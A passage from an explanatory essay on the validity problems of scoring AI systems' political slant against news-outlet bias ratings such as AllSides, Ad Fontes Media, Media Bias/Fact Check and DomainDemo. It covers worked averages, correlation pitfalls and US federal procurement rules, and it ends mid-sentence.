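# Media bias ratings as a yardstick for the political slant of AI systems: problems of validity

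## What does it mean to score an AI system's political slant against an outside reference?

An AI system has a political slant if its answers systematically tend to favour one political side in what they assert, how they frame the matter, what they leave out or which sources they use. Most writers on the subject call this bias. It has become a public concern because people now ask chatbots about politics. The essay *AI's Political Architecture* cites a survey estimate that one in five Americans ask ChatGPT political questions.

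Researchers, advocacy groups and government buyers usually measure an AI system's political slant by comparing its output with an outside reference whose politics they take as known. The reference might be a table of left-right ratings for news outlets, a political quiz, or the phrases that each party favours. The result can depend as much on the reference as on the system.

### Five outlets and an average

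Suppose someone asks an assistant whether a higher minimum wage costs jobs. The assistant replies in a few paragraphs, with ten citations to five news outlets. An auditor looks up each outlet in a table of ratings that runs from −2 (left) through 0 (centre) to +2 (right), takes the average, and reports it as the assistant's lean. The usual average is the citation-weighted score, in which each outlet counts as often as the assistant cites it:

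S = Σ wᵢ rᵢ

Here wᵢ is outlet i's share of the citations, rᵢ is its rating, and the shares add up to 1. With invented numbers:

| Outlet | Citations | Share w | Rating r | w × r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wire service | 4 | 0.4 | −1 | −0.4 |
| National newspaper | 2 | 0.2 | −2 | −0.4 |
| Public broadcaster | 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Business daily | 1 | 0.1 | +1 | +0.1 |
| Cable channel | 1 | 0.1 | +2 | +0.2 |
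| Total | 10 | 1.0 | | S = −0.5 |

So S = −0.5, and the auditor writes that the assistant leans left.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result is sensitive to the weighting and to individual ratings. If the auditor counts each outlet once instead of weighting by citations, the five ratings sum to zero and the lean disappears. If the weights stay the same and the wire service's rating changes from −1 to 0, S shrinks to −0.1. Changing one outlet's rating by d moves S by wᵢ × d, so a rating change for an outlet with 40% of the citations has four times the effect of the same change for an outlet with 10%. The average also hides spread, because an assistant that takes half its citations from outlets at −2 and half from outlets at +2 gets the same score as one that cites only centre-rated outlets.

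AllSides, an American company that rates news outlets, also uses those ratings to score news aggregators (services such as Google News that collect other publishers' stories). Its staff gather the stories on an aggregator's homepage and match each one to the rating of the outlet that published it. The Dallas Express describes the result as a single number for each aggregator, which is more negative the further left the aggregator leans.

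### From an answer to a verdict

To score an AI system's slant, an auditor collects the system's output, chooses a unit to score (a citation, a sentence, or a quiz answer), assigns each unit a score from the outside reference, aggregates the scores, and makes a claim such as "it leans left." Each step needs an assumption, and an early mistake carries through to the final claim.

The output being scored has to resemble what users get, and an AI system may use different sources when the question, the wording or the day changes. Fox News reported how Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude each answered one question about Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate in Maine, and faulted them for skipping or softening a controversy over his old Reddit posts. The omission may well be real, but slant is a systematic tendency, and one question about one candidate can't establish it. An auditor needs many questions,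 chosen without regard to the answers. Wording matters too. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a project of the conservative watchdog Media Research Center (MRC), asked ChatGPT to say in one word whether Republicans or Democrats were more responsible for that year's government shutdown. The group called the prompt entirely neutral. It names no favourite, but it leaves little room for the kind of answer a user would get by asking what caused the shutdown.

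The unit being measured must also reflect the system's slant. Citations are easy to count, but counting them doesn't show why an assistant cited an outlet. It may have done so for an unemployment figure, or to contradict the outlet. An answer can also draw on a balanced list of sources and still be slanted in its wording.

The reference score then has to fit that unit, so a rating for a whole outlet has to hold for the particular article. NewsBusters' *Apple News After Viral MRC Study, Ups Right-Leaning Outlets Inclusion* (2026), an MRC report on the Apple News app, lists a few right-leaning stories, including Fox News items on the rise of colon cancer and a delayed NASA launch. Each counts as one right-leaning story, just as a Fox News piece on immigration would.

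Aggregating the ratings often distorts the result, because the auditor has to choose weights and decide what to do with unrated sources. Auditors usually drop those sources, which inflates the shares of all the others. This hardly mattered in the Apple News count, since 530 of the 560 stories came from outlets with an AllSides rating. But for an assistant that mostly cites government statistics, court rulings and journal articles, the auditor might end up scoring only a small share of its citations.

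Finally, to call a score of −0.5 "slanted", the auditor needs a baseline, meaning the mix of sources that a system without slant would produce. Zero on the rater's scale is one candidate, but not an obviously good one. If most of the reporting on minimum wages comes from outlets rated −1, an assistant that picked articles at random would score close to −1. AllSides uses an equal split as its baseline. It calls its own homepage the most balanced of those it analysed because about a third of the articles come from each of left, centre and right, according to its own ratings.

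Claims about slant also vary in strength. "This assistant mostly cites outlets that AllSides places left of centre" is a description that the citation count supports. "This assistant favours the left" is an inference that depends on every step above. "Its developers made it favour the left" is a claim about intention, which a count of sources cannot establish.

### Three families of reference

The first family consists of outlet ratings and audience scores. An outlet rating is a left-right score or label that a rating agency gives to a whole news outlet, using some mix of expert review, panels and surveys. Researchers compute an outlet's audience score from the politics of the people who read or share it. Either can serve as rᵢ in the formula.

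An auditor can instead give the system a political-orientation test with a fixed set of answers, such as the Political Compass, and use the test's scoring key to convert the system's answers into a position on an economic and a social axis. The unit being scored is the quiz answer, and the reference is the scoring key.

The reference can be partisan text, such as speeches in Congress, where each speaker's party is known. Researchers find phrases that one party uses far more than the other ("death tax" among Republicans, "estate tax" among Democrats) and then check which party's phrases appear more often in the system's writing.

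The three families overlap. Rozado (2025) drew on all of them in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. He gave AI models three quizzes and compared their writing with two lists of 1,000 two-word phrases from congressional remarks. To check that counting phrases was a sound method, he tried it on articles from 48 news outlets and compared the results with those outlets' AllSides ratings. The evidence for the phrase-counting method therefore depends partly on the outlet ratings, and an error in the ratings could affect the check unnoticed. Rozado acknowledges that quizzes have calibration biases and that any other method might too, which means roughly that the instrument's zero may be in the wrong place.

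### A steady number can still be wrong

Measurement theory has terms for what can go wrong here, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies them to computer systems. The construct is what someone wants to measure, as distinct from the number the measurement produces. In the example above, slant is the construct and −0.5 is the number.

People can agree about every output of an AI system and still disagree about what counts as political bias. In October 2025 OpenAI published a study of political bias in ChatGPT that measured five things: dismissing a user's viewpoint, amplifying a user's tone, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side of an issue, and refusing political questions without cause. MRC Free Speech America objected that this list misses obvious cases, such as which party ChatGPT blames for a shutdown, and told the company to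 broaden its understanding of political bias. The group also counted OpenAI's licensing deals with left-leaning publishers as a sign of bias, which none of the five categories covers. More data would not settle this disagreement, because the two sides define political bias differently.

Validity is the degree to which a measure captures its construct and supports the conclusion drawn from it, so it depends on how the measure is used. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, lists components of validity that Jacobs and Wallach distinguish, and several apply directly to S. Does S cover all the relevant aspects of the construct? A source count covers source choice, but not slant as a whole. Does S agree with other measures of the same construct? Does it pick up a different construct by accident, such as an outlet's prestige? Does it predict anything else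 that slant should predict?

Consistency is a separate property, the degree to which repeated measurements give the same result. Measurement theorists call this reliability, but people who rate news use that word for an outlet's factual trustworthiness, so "consistency" is less ambiguous.

A measure can be very consistent and still invalid. Bathroom scales that read three kilos heavy will do so every morning. For S the same point takes one line of algebra. Suppose each rating equals the outlet's true position tᵢ plus an error eᵢ. Then

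S = Σ wᵢ tᵢ + Σ wᵢ eᵢ

Asking the assistant ten thousand more questions gives a more precise estimate of the shares wᵢ but doesn't reduce the errors eᵢ, which are in the reference. If the rater has placed the centre half a point too far to the right, every outlet is rated half a point too far left. Because the shares add up to 1, S is then off by exactly −0.5, which is the whole lean in the worked example. The auditor could repeat the test every day for a year, get −0.5 each time, and report the result with tiny error bars.

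Comparisons between systems are more reliable than a single system's score. If two assistants are scored with the same ratings, a uniform shift in those ratings changes both scores equally and leaves the difference between them unchanged. An error in one outlet's rating does affect the difference, unless both assistants cite that outlet equally often.

Agencies often publish categories such as "lean left" alongside or instead of numbers, and these labels can distort comparisons between outlets. If the cut-off between centre and lean left is −0.5, for example, an outlet at −0.45 is centre and one at −0.55 is lean left, though hardly anyone could tell them apart by reading them. A tally of left, centre and right outlets would put those two in different groups, but would put the outlet at −0.55 in the same group as one at −1.9.

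Scoring a system against a "true position" assumes that there is one. Ground truth is a reference that people treat as correct, so that any departure from it counts as the system's error or lean. Sometimes that is reasonable, as when a biopsy serves as ground truth for a program that reads scans. *AI's Political Architecture* argues that contested political issues have no ground truth, and that one can only compare the slant of different outputs with one another. Even if that goes too far, outlet ratings are a problematic ground truth because they are judgments, or summaries of an audience's politics. An auditor who uses them this way treats a disagreement between the assistant and the rater as the assistant's fault.

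### Why governments and campaigners want a number

In the United States, these verdicts can now affect federal contracts. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be factually accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" whose answers are not distorted to favour an ideology. Developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgments in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A vendor that violates the terms and does not fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay the cost of removing the system. The order does not specify how to measure slant.

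The follow-up guidance did not supply one either. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025), director of the White House budget office, gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to put the principles into their purchasing rules. Agencies that want more than basic documentation may ask vendors for the results of the vendors' own bias tests, such as tests with pairs of prompts on political topics. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo in *Lawfare* for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

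The demand has since appeared in contract language. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a memo of 20 October makes compliance mandatory in the Pentagon's purchases and supplies template clauses. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's central purchasing, mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles" from its new clause but kept a right to run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". Contractors must also report, within seven days, any material change that significantly increases the bias of a model's outputs, which requires measuring bias before and after the change.

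Advocacy groups already publish measurements of slant. One group, the Media Research Center (MRC), reported that none of 620 top stories on Apple News in January 2026 came from a conservative source. According to the Associated Press article *Trump’s FTC chief says he’s not the ‘speech police’* (2026), Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), was responding to that report when he wrote to Apple's chief executive in February about reports that Apple News boosts left-wing sources and suppresses right-wing ones. The FTC said that such favouritism could break consumer-protection law if, for instance, it contradicts the app's terms of service. The MRC's list of "leftist" outlets includes the Associated Press. For its February follow-up, the MRC took the top 20 stories each morning, gave each one its outlet's AllSides label and counted the labels.

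Apple's editors pick those stories, so the count reflects the choices of people, not of an AI system. It is less clear who or what picks the stories in Google News. MRC Free Speech America (2026) presented a similar count of Google News sources as evidence of slant in AI products, arguing that algorithms choose the stories. The Dallas Express, reporting on an AllSides audit that the White House press secretary promoted in April, describes the sections AllSides examined as human-curated. Neither the MRC's Apple News tally nor the AllSides audit scored the text of any article. Both classified a story's politics by the AllSides rating of its publisher.

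## How do rating agencies and researchers give a news outlet a political score?

The AllSides ratings behind both of those counts summarise how people perceive an outlet's news. Other raters compare an outlet with elected politicians, score its ideology with a formula, or work out which party's voters share its links. These methods measure different things, though their results can look interchangeable to an auditor because each places an outlet between left and right. An outlet can therefore move on one scale for reasons that wouldn't move it on another.

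### Perceived slant: blind surveys and panels

AllSides uses two main procedures. In a blind survey, readers rate an outlet's news without knowing which outlet produced it. In an editorial review, a politically mixed panel examines the outlet's work knowing which outlet it is. The ratings normally cover only online written content, and AllSides often rates an outlet's opinion pages separately.

*February 2023 Blind Bias Survey Results* (Mastrine, Weinzierl and Gable, 2023) describes an AllSides survey in which 1,125 people rated five outlets. Two staff members, one leaning left and one leaning right, collected 12 items from each outlet. These were the top five headlines on each of two days and the opening of its main story on each of two big political events. They removed names, logos and photos. Respondents first read three articles on a single topic from "anchor" outlets, chosen to show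 the range from left to right, and then placed each unnamed outlet on an 11-point scale. AllSides chose anchors whose existing ratings it was confident in, so its older ratings help to calibrate the new ones.

Respondents also sort themselves into five political groups with the help of a quiz on the company's website. AllSides averages the answers within each group, converts them to a scale from −9 to +9, and then averages the five groups. For Fox News the group averages, starting with left-wing respondents and ending with right-wing ones, were 4.02, 3.51, 2.49, 2.34 and 2.70. The result was

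(4.02 + 3.51 + 2.49 + 2.34 + 2.70) / 5 = 3.01

An outlet is "left" at −3.00 or below, "lean left" from −2.99 to −1.00, and "centre" from −0.99 to +0.99, with "lean right" and "right" mirroring the ranges on the left. Fox News was therefore rated "right", by a hundredth of a point. Only 64 of the 834 people who rated it were in the right-wing group, but together they counted for as much as the 239 in the centre group. If every respondent had counted equally, the average would have been 2.89 and the label "lean right".

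In an editorial review, according to AllSides, six to nine reviewers, with equal numbers from left, centre and right, study the outlet's homepage, story choice, photos and wording, and may go back six months. Each reviewer forms a private view, the group discusses the outlet, and each reviewer then picks a number from −6 to +6. AllSides averages the numbers within each political group and then across the three groups, but the panel can replace the result with another number if everyone present agrees. A smaller version uses three reviewers. AllSides says it doesn't use a scoring rubric because a rubric might average a neutral photo scored 0 and a wildly slanted headline scored 8 to a moderate 4, although most readers would only notice the headline.

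In December 2025 the company added a more structured version, in which six reviewers independently score 15 headlines and seven full articles chosen at random from several days of an outlet's homepage, with the articles counting for more (AllSides, 2026). The Bulwark, the first outlet reviewed this way, moved from lean right to left (−3.57). Reviewers cited pieces that compared Trump's immigration policy with Nazism and that remarked on the president "dozing off" in cabinet meetings. A rating of perceived slant can conflate hostility to a Republican president with left-wing views on tax or abortion.

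How AllSides combines its surveys and panels is less clear. According to its introduction to the numerical scale, it uses the same cut-offs for both, even though the survey scale is 50% longer. The centre category therefore covers a ninth of the distance from the midpoint to either end of the survey scale, but a sixth of that distance on the panel scale. An outlet's final score depends on which reviews it has had and when, and AllSides calls its final ratings "ultimately subjective". WIRED, for example, scored −0.31 (centre) in a December 2024 survey, two panels then rated it left, and AllSides gave it a final score of −4.07.

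AllSides' *Washington Post* page lists a survey score of −1.01 and a score of −1.63 from a three-person panel. It presents the final rating, also −1.63, as the average of the two, but their average is −1.32. Both −1.63 and −1.32 fall in lean left, so the error would affect a citation-weighted score but not a count of labels.

### Whose centre?

The survey that gave the Post −1.01 also shows how much "centre" depends on who is rating. Among the 761 respondents in December 2024, Democrats on average rated the Post as centre, while Republicans and Independents rated it as lean left. When AllSides grouped respondents by their own declared leanings, people on the left rated it as centre and everyone else, including self-described centrists, rated it as lean left.

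The newspaper's name can't explain this, because nobody saw it. Both sides read the same extracts but placed the middle differently. Discussing the votes that readers cast on its website, AllSides plausibly suggests that a liberal group might call an outlet centre because it matches their own views, which they take to be the middle. If so, the published label is a compromise between several ideas of the middle, and a score of −1.01 is about as near to centre as a left-leaning rating can be. An auditor who counts a Post citation as left-leaning adopts the view of the survey's Republicans and Independents, perhaps without noticing.

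In AllSides' *Rating the Bias of CBS News, Newsweek, The Daily Wire, MS NOW* (2025), Republicans rated The Hill lean left, while Democrats and Independents rated it centre.

Partisans don't always see their own side's outlets as neutral, so an auditor can't correct for partisan perception by assuming that they do. In the February 2023 survey by Mastrine and colleagues, Democrats gave CNN −1.05 and Republicans gave it +0.07, so only the Democrats saw a lean to the left. In a 2020 survey, most left-wing respondents thought the Post leaned right, which AllSides itself found puzzling.

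AllSides' surveys roughly measure the slant that politically varied AllSides readers perceive in a small sample of an outlet's news, while its editorial reviews measure the slant that a trained panel perceives in a larger sample. The company's description of its ratings as "the average judgment of all Americans" is too strong. All the survey respondents in February 2023 came through AllSides' own emails or homepage, so they were already interested in media bias, and weighting the five groups equally doesn't reproduce their sizes in the population.

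AllSides admits much of this. It says that surveys give only a snapshot, that its panels can't include every political viewpoint, and that "There is no 'accurate' measure of media bias." In *Bias Busters* (2025), a *Columbia Journalism Review* article, the company's editor in chief, Henry Brechter, calls the current system "too confined to the left/right binary". The article also reports that most of the company's revenue now comes from services to clients such as Newsweek and the Associated Press, both of which it rates. That is an obvious conflict of interest, though AllSides doesn't seem to have favored the Associated Press. In early 2025, it kept the news service at left (−3.10) after a survey had put it at only −2.03.

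### Distance from elected politicians

Ad Fontes Media grew out of a chart that Vanessa Otero, then a patent lawyer, drew as a hobby in 2016. Its 40 active analysts score individual articles and episodes, and the company builds each outlet's rating from those scores. *Content Analysis Methodology Paper* (Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues, 2026) reports a total of 94,600 scored articles and episodes from about 4,770 fully rated sources.

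Three analysts, one each from the left, centre and right, usually meet on a video call. They read an article separately and give it two scores, one for bias from −42 to +42 and one for reliability from 0 to 64. If all three are within eight points of one another on both scales, the company averages their scores. Otherwise, the analysts explain their scores and may change them. If they still disagree, the article goes to another panel. This procedure probably catches careless readings, but it also creates some of the agreement among the final scores, so that agreement isn't independent evidence that the scores are right.

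The bias score is based on the political positions an article advocates, its language about issues and opponents, and what it includes or omits. The reliability score depends on genre as well as accuracy. Fact reporting should score between 48 and 64, analysis between 32 and 48, and opinion between 24 and 32, so an honest and well-argued column will normally score below a routine news report.

Unlike AllSides, Ad Fontes tries to tie its axis to something other than its raters' own views, namely the policy positions of current US elected officials. Each party's median leaders mark the line between "strong" and "hyper-partisan", and the most extreme officials relevant to an issue mark the line beyond which content counts as "most extreme". The score therefore measures an outlet's position relative to today's politicians, and Otero and colleagues say that they don't measure bias against "a timeless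 or universal norm".

An outlet's score could therefore change even if its writing doesn't. Suppose Republican leaders move to the right on trade. An article defending their old position would now be to the left of them, and analysts who apply the definitions strictly would score it closer to the centre than before. That's sensible for placing an outlet in this year's politics, but it's a problem for tracking an AI system over several years, because the scale can change as well as the system.

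An outlet's overall score isn't a plain average of its articles either. The company selects prominent articles by hand, at least 15 per outlet, and gives extra weight to those with a bias score beyond 6 points in either direction or a reliability score below 24. It keeps the exact weights secret. With invented ones, the effect is easy to see. Take ten articles, eight at 0 and two at −20. Their plain average is −4. If each partisan article counts three times, the average becomes

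(8 × 0 + 2 × 3 × −20) / (8 + 2 × 3) = −8.6

Ad Fontes Media gives unreliable articles extra weight because, it argues, reputable outlets should never publish misleading or false material, and a plain average would overrate outlets that do. It also says that the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal skew left and right, respectively, "due in large part to their ...". So if an assistant cites a news report from either paper, the paper's rating may mostly reflect opinion pieces that the assistant didn't use. The company gives the Washington Post a bias score of −6.60 and a reliability score of 39.54.

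An outlet can score near zero because it reports facts with little comment, takes a centrist position, carries partisan material from both sides, or avoids politics. Ad Fontes explained in an article for Poynter (2023) that the podcast *The Joe Rogan Experience* scores near the centre because its strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing episodes offset each other. Otero and colleagues warn that the middle is neither neutral nor necessarily best, which complicates using zero as the baseline in an audit.

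Since March 2025 the company has rated media in countries such as Germany and Canada against each country's own political spectrum. A German outlet and an American one that both score −10 are each somewhat to the left by their own country's standards, but an auditor can learn little from those scores about how the two compare with each other. If an assistant cites both outlets, averaging their scores combines positions on two different political spectrums.

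The 2026 paper divides the bias axis into nine categories of 12 points each, which would take up 108 points, but the axis has only 84. The earlier version, in Otero's *White Paper* (2021), had seven categories, which fit. Otero also admits plainly there that all the scores "rely on an assumption" that the chart is a valid way of rating news. In its *Methodology*, Ad Fontes Media answers "Yes it is!" to the question of whether the chart is itself biased, and describes its analysts as people with "subjective biases" who apply detailed standards. Such standards help analysts apply the chart consistently, but they can't show that the chart measures slant.

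### Ideology by formula

Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website that rates news sources, publishes its whole formula. Since January 2025, according to Media Bias Fact Check's *Methodology*, reviewers have given each outlet four scores between −10 and +10 and combined them like this:

B = 0.35E + 0.35V + 0.15N + 0.15O

E is the economic system the outlet promotes, from communism (−10) to radical laissez-faire capitalism (+10). V is its position on social values, N the balance of its straight news reporting, and O the slant of its opinion pieces and editorials. The website gives a worked example:

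| Component | Score | Weight | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economic: regulated market economy | −2.5 | 0.35 | −0.875 |
| Social: progressive liberalism | −7.5 | 0.35 | −2.625 |
| News: moderate left reporting | −5 | 0.15 | −0.75 |
| Editorials: neutral | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Total | | | −4.25 |

The website's own total is −4.26 because it rounds each contribution before adding them. The outlet gets the label "left-center", which covers scores from −2.0 to −4.9.

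Economic and social ideology make up 70% of MBFC's score, and the balance of news reporting makes up 15%. If the outlet in the example made its news coverage perfectly balanced and changed nothing else, its score would go from −4.25 to −3.5, and its label would stay the same. An outlet with centrist positions and neutral editorials whose news stories exclusively promote left-wing perspectives would get −10 for news balance but only −1.5 overall, which falls within "least biased" (−1.9 to +1.9). This second example is artificial, since a reviewer would probably treat such reporting as evidence of the outlet's social values too. Still, MBFC's score mainly measures the ideology an outlet promotes, with slant in its reporting as a minor component. An auditor interested in the news reports that an assistant cites would need roughly the opposite weighting.

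The formula is more precise than the evidence behind it. Reviewers must read at least 10 headlines and five full news stories, and they decide for themselves whether an outlet's social values rate −5 or −7.5. That choice alone moves the total by 0.875. Contractors and volunteers may contribute research, but the primary editor has the final say on ratings, to keep them consistent across the database. This may well make the ratings more uniform, but it also lets one person's idea of the centre affect every rating, whereas AllSides and Ad Fontes at least try to balance their raters politically.

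Media Bias Fact Check's (MBFC's) current ratings include outlets scored both before and after it introduced a new formula, so an auditor who downloads them gets a mixture of two methods. *Washington Post* (2016), an MBFC entry last updated in December 2024, uses the older method and places the paper at left-centre "based on editorial positions that moderately favor the left". Two months after that update, according to AllSides, the Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, announced that the opinion section would concentrate on defending personal liberties and free markets. The stated grounds for the rating may therefore be out of date, even if the news coverage hasn't changed.

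Media Bias Fact Check acknowledges that there is no accepted scientific formula for political bias, and does not claim that its ratings are "perfectly objective or scientifically conclusive". It also says that its scale is still tailored mainly to American politics and that users should apply its ratings to whole sources. The bias label also affects a separate credibility rating, so the two aren't independent.

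### Which voters share the links

Researchers can also score an outlet by its audience, without using panels or reviewers. In *DomainDemo*, Yang, Goel and colleagues (2025) matched more than 1.5 million Twitter users to US voter records by name and location, accepting a match only when it was unique in its area. They collected the links that these people shared between May 2011 and April 2022 and scored over 129,000 websites, far more than any rating agency covers.

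The score compares the two parties' users:

P = (r − d) / (r + d)

Here r is the share of the panel's Republicans who shared a site at least once, and d is the same share for Democrats. P runs from −1, when only Democrats share the site, to +1, when only Republicans do. If 23% of Republicans and 30% of Democrats had shared a link to CNN (invented percentages), then

P = (0.23 − 0.30) / (0.23 + 0.30) = −0.132

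which happens to be CNN's actual score.

Even party membership is partly an estimate. The voter records lacked party registration for 20 states, home to 42.7% of the users, so Yang and colleagues used a data vendor's prediction of how likely each person was to vote Democrat. Among people registered with one of the two parties, the prediction matched the registration 94% of the time.

The score measures the partisan make-up of the people who share an outlet, which can differ from the slant of its content. People share articles to mock them as well as to recommend them, and a quoted tweet with an angry comment counts as a share. The score also depends on where an outlet's audience lives. The local news site wickedlocal.com, in Massachusetts, scores −0.387, nearly three times as far left as CNN, and news9.com, a local outlet in Oklahoma City, scores +0.297. Both have audiences concentrated in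 their own states, and Massachusetts votes heavily Democratic while Oklahoma votes heavily Republican. An unslanted report on a burst water main would be shared mostly by Democrats in Massachusetts and mostly by Republicans in Oklahoma. An outlet's score can also shift when its readers change, even if its journalists write as they did before.

The zero point has its own problem. Democrats in the panel shared an average of 74.9 different sites each, and Republicans 54.5. A site that users of each party shared in proportion to those overall habits would score

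(54.5 − 74.9) / (54.5 + 74.9) = −0.16

which is slightly to the left of CNN. So an auditor with zero as the baseline would say that CNN's audience leans Democratic, and one who adjusted for how much each party shares would put it a little on the Republican side. Yang and colleagues list the difference in sharing habits as a limitation, and warn that zero doesn't necessarily mean politically neutral. They also state that their scores "do not evaluate the content characteristics" of websites.

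Yang and colleagues argue that audiences are a useful proxy, since earlier research found a close association between an outlet's audience and its leanings. That seems right as a rough guide, because people often share what they agree with. Audience scores also don't depend on anyone's opinion of what a slanted article looks like. But their scores track other audience-based measures more closely than they track the agencies' ratings, which they take as a sign that the two kinds of score measure different things. The data end in April 2022, so the scores don't reflect later changes in an outlet or its readership.

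### The four references side by side

The four scales measure different things, so dividing each score by its scale's maximum doesn't make the scores comparable. This rescaling would put the Post at −0.27 for AllSides (−1.63 out of 6) and −0.16 for Ad Fontes (−6.60 out of 42), but the ends of the scales have different meanings. The left end of the AllSides panel scale is the most left-wing slant a reviewer can assign, the left end of Ad Fontes' scale lies beyond the most extreme elected officials, MBFC's economic scale ends at communism, and a DomainDemo score of −1 requires only that no Republican in the panel shared the site.

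The agencies also update their ratings at different intervals. Ad Fontes has the clearest rule. In *Content Analysis Methodology Paper*, Otero, Von Wald and colleagues (2024) promised to rate at least five new articles a month from each of the top 50 sources and 12 a year from each of the top 1,000.

| | AllSides | Ad Fontes Media | Media Bias Fact Check | DomainDemo (Yang and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
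| Construct | Slant that a politically mixed group perceives | Position relative to current politicians, with extra weight on partisan content | Mainly the economic and social ideology an outlet promotes | Partisan make-up of the people who share an outlet |
| Unit | Samples of an outlet's online written content | Article or episode, combined into an outlet score | Whole outlet, from at least 10 headlines and 5 stories | Website, from links shared on Twitter |
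| Raters | Survey respondents; panels from left, centre and right | At least three analysts, from left, centre and right | Reviewers, with a primary editor who has the final say | None; sharing by 1.5 million users matched to voter records |
| Scale | −9 to +9 (surveys); −6 to +6 (panels and final rating) | −42 to +42 for bias; 0 to 64 for reliability | −10 to +10 | −1 to +1 |
| Country | United States | United States; other countries on their own spectrum since March 2025 | Scale tailored mainly to US politics | Registered US voters |
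| Update rule | Case by case, prompted by reader feedback, search traffic and gaps in existing reviews | Continuous, popular sources first; scores over five years old are being phased out | New formula applies when an outlet is reviewed or re-reviewed | None; data cover May 2011 to April 2022 |

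## How well do the ratings agree with one another and with themselves over time?

The four references measure different things, but they put news outlets in broadly the same order from left to right. They agree much less about where the centre is and which label a particular outlet should get. An auditor who wants to say that an AI system leans left needs the order, the centre and the individual labels.

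### How closely the rankings match

Researchers usually report agreement between raters as a correlation, a number between −1 and +1. It is +1 when one rater's scores rise in perfect step with the other's, and close to 0 when there's no such pattern. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, while Spearman's uses only the order in which each rater ranks the outlets.

In the largest comparison, Yang and colleagues checked their audience score, DomainDemo, against seven other sets of ratings. It correlates at 0.92 to 0.94 with three other audience-based measures, the largest of which has 2,480 websites in common with it. The correlation is 0.77 with MBFC (2,986 websites) and 0.74 with AllSides (189), but only 0.61 with the votes of AllSides' readers and 0.49 with ratings by online crowd workers (358). *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), which uses DomainDemo to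 classify news outlets, says these checks found "high levels of agreement" with MBFC and AllSides. That is generous, because individual outlets can still rank quite differently in two sets of ratings that correlate at 0.74.

Some smaller studies report higher figures. Arnold and Küpfer (2024), in *Structuring Quantitative Image Analysis with Object Prominence*, needed the political positions of eight outlets to test a method for analysing news photographs. Two research assistants read 120 articles about climate change, 15 from each outlet, without seeing where they came from, and scored each article from −5 (far left) to +5 (far right). The outlet averages correlated at 0.92 with MBFC's scores and at 0.95 with Ad Fontes's.

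Those figures are based on seven outlets for MBFC and eight for Ad Fontes. With only seven, the usual 95% interval around 0.92 runs from about 0.54 to 0.99. The outlets also came from a collection of left-wing, right-wing and extreme sources, so none was chosen for being centrist. Raters can agree much more easily that Wonkette is to the left of Breitbart than on the order of two wire services.

The lowest figure comes from comparing AllSides with a measure based on wording. In 2005 the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro scored newspapers by how often they used phrases typical of each party in Congress. Wen Yang (2024), in *Are There Echo Chambers in the US News Ecosystem?*, compared those scores with AllSides' labels and found a correlation of 0.45, which means one measure accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other. The reported p-value, just under 0.005, implies about 37 matched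 outlets. It shows only that the correlation probably isn't zero, though Yang took the result as support for both measures.

The AllSides labels are much newer than the newspaper text, so some of the gap could reflect real change at the newspapers. That probably isn't the main reason, because the phrase measure correlated at only about 0.4 with human ratings from its own time, on the website Mondo Times. The gap more likely exists because choice of phrases differs from perceived slant, and because a sample of daily newspapers has few outlets at the extremes.

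### The same order can give opposite verdicts

Suppose an AI system cites five outlets equally often, and rater B scores each outlet two points further left than rater A does. The labels below use AllSides' cut-offs.

| Outlet | Rater A | Rater B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1 (lean left) | −3 (left) |
| 2 | 0 (centre) | −2 (lean left) |
| 3 | +1 (lean right) | −1 (lean left) |
| 4 | +2 (lean right) | 0 (centre) |
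| 5 | +3 (right) | +1 (lean right) |
| Average | +1 | −1 |

The system leans right according to A and left according to B, and the two raters don't give a single outlet the same label. Yet their correlation is exactly 1. Pearson's formula shows why:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the scores that raters A and B give outlet i, and ā and b̄ are their averages. The formula subtracts each rater's average from that rater's scores. If B's scores are all two points lower, B's average is also two points lower, and the difference cancels. Stretching or shrinking one rater's scale makes no difference either. A correlation therefore can't show whether two raters agree on where zero lies, which an auditor needs to know before calling a system left-leaning.

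Something similar happens with the real scores that Arnold and Küpfer report. Seven of their outlets (three on the left and four on the right) have a numerical MBFC score. The hand-coded scores for those seven average −0.28, slightly left, while the MBFC scores average +2.06, which would be "right-center" for a single outlet. An AI system that cited each of the seven once would lean left by the hand-coded scores and right by MBFC's, even though the two sets of scores correlate at 0.92.

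Most of the discrepancy comes from the right-wing outlets. The coders gave Newsmax 0.13, Breitbart 0.60 and Fox News 0.63, all close to neutral on a scale that ends at 5, while MBFC gives all three about 8 out of 10. The coders read only 15 articles per outlet, all on one topic, so their scores don't show that MBFC is wrong. But an auditor who saw only the correlation would not know that the two references disagree about whether Newsmax is noticeably right-wing.

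Labels can also differ even when the rankings nearly match. *FrIdéo* (2026) combines several kinds of evidence to score 30 French news outlets. When MBFC's ratings are left out of that evidence, the resulting scores correlate with MBFC's at 0.92 across the 15 outlets available for comparison. Only six of those outlets get the same label from both, while eight are one category apart and one is further off.

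### Extreme outlets inflate the correlation

A correlation also depends on which outlets are in the sample. Take four outlets near the centre. Rater A scores them −1, −1, +1 and +1, and rater B scores them −1, +1, −1 and +1. The correlation is 0, so B's scores are no help at all in predicting A's. Now add one outlet that both raters put at −6 and one that both put at +6. Both averages are still zero, and the correlation becomes

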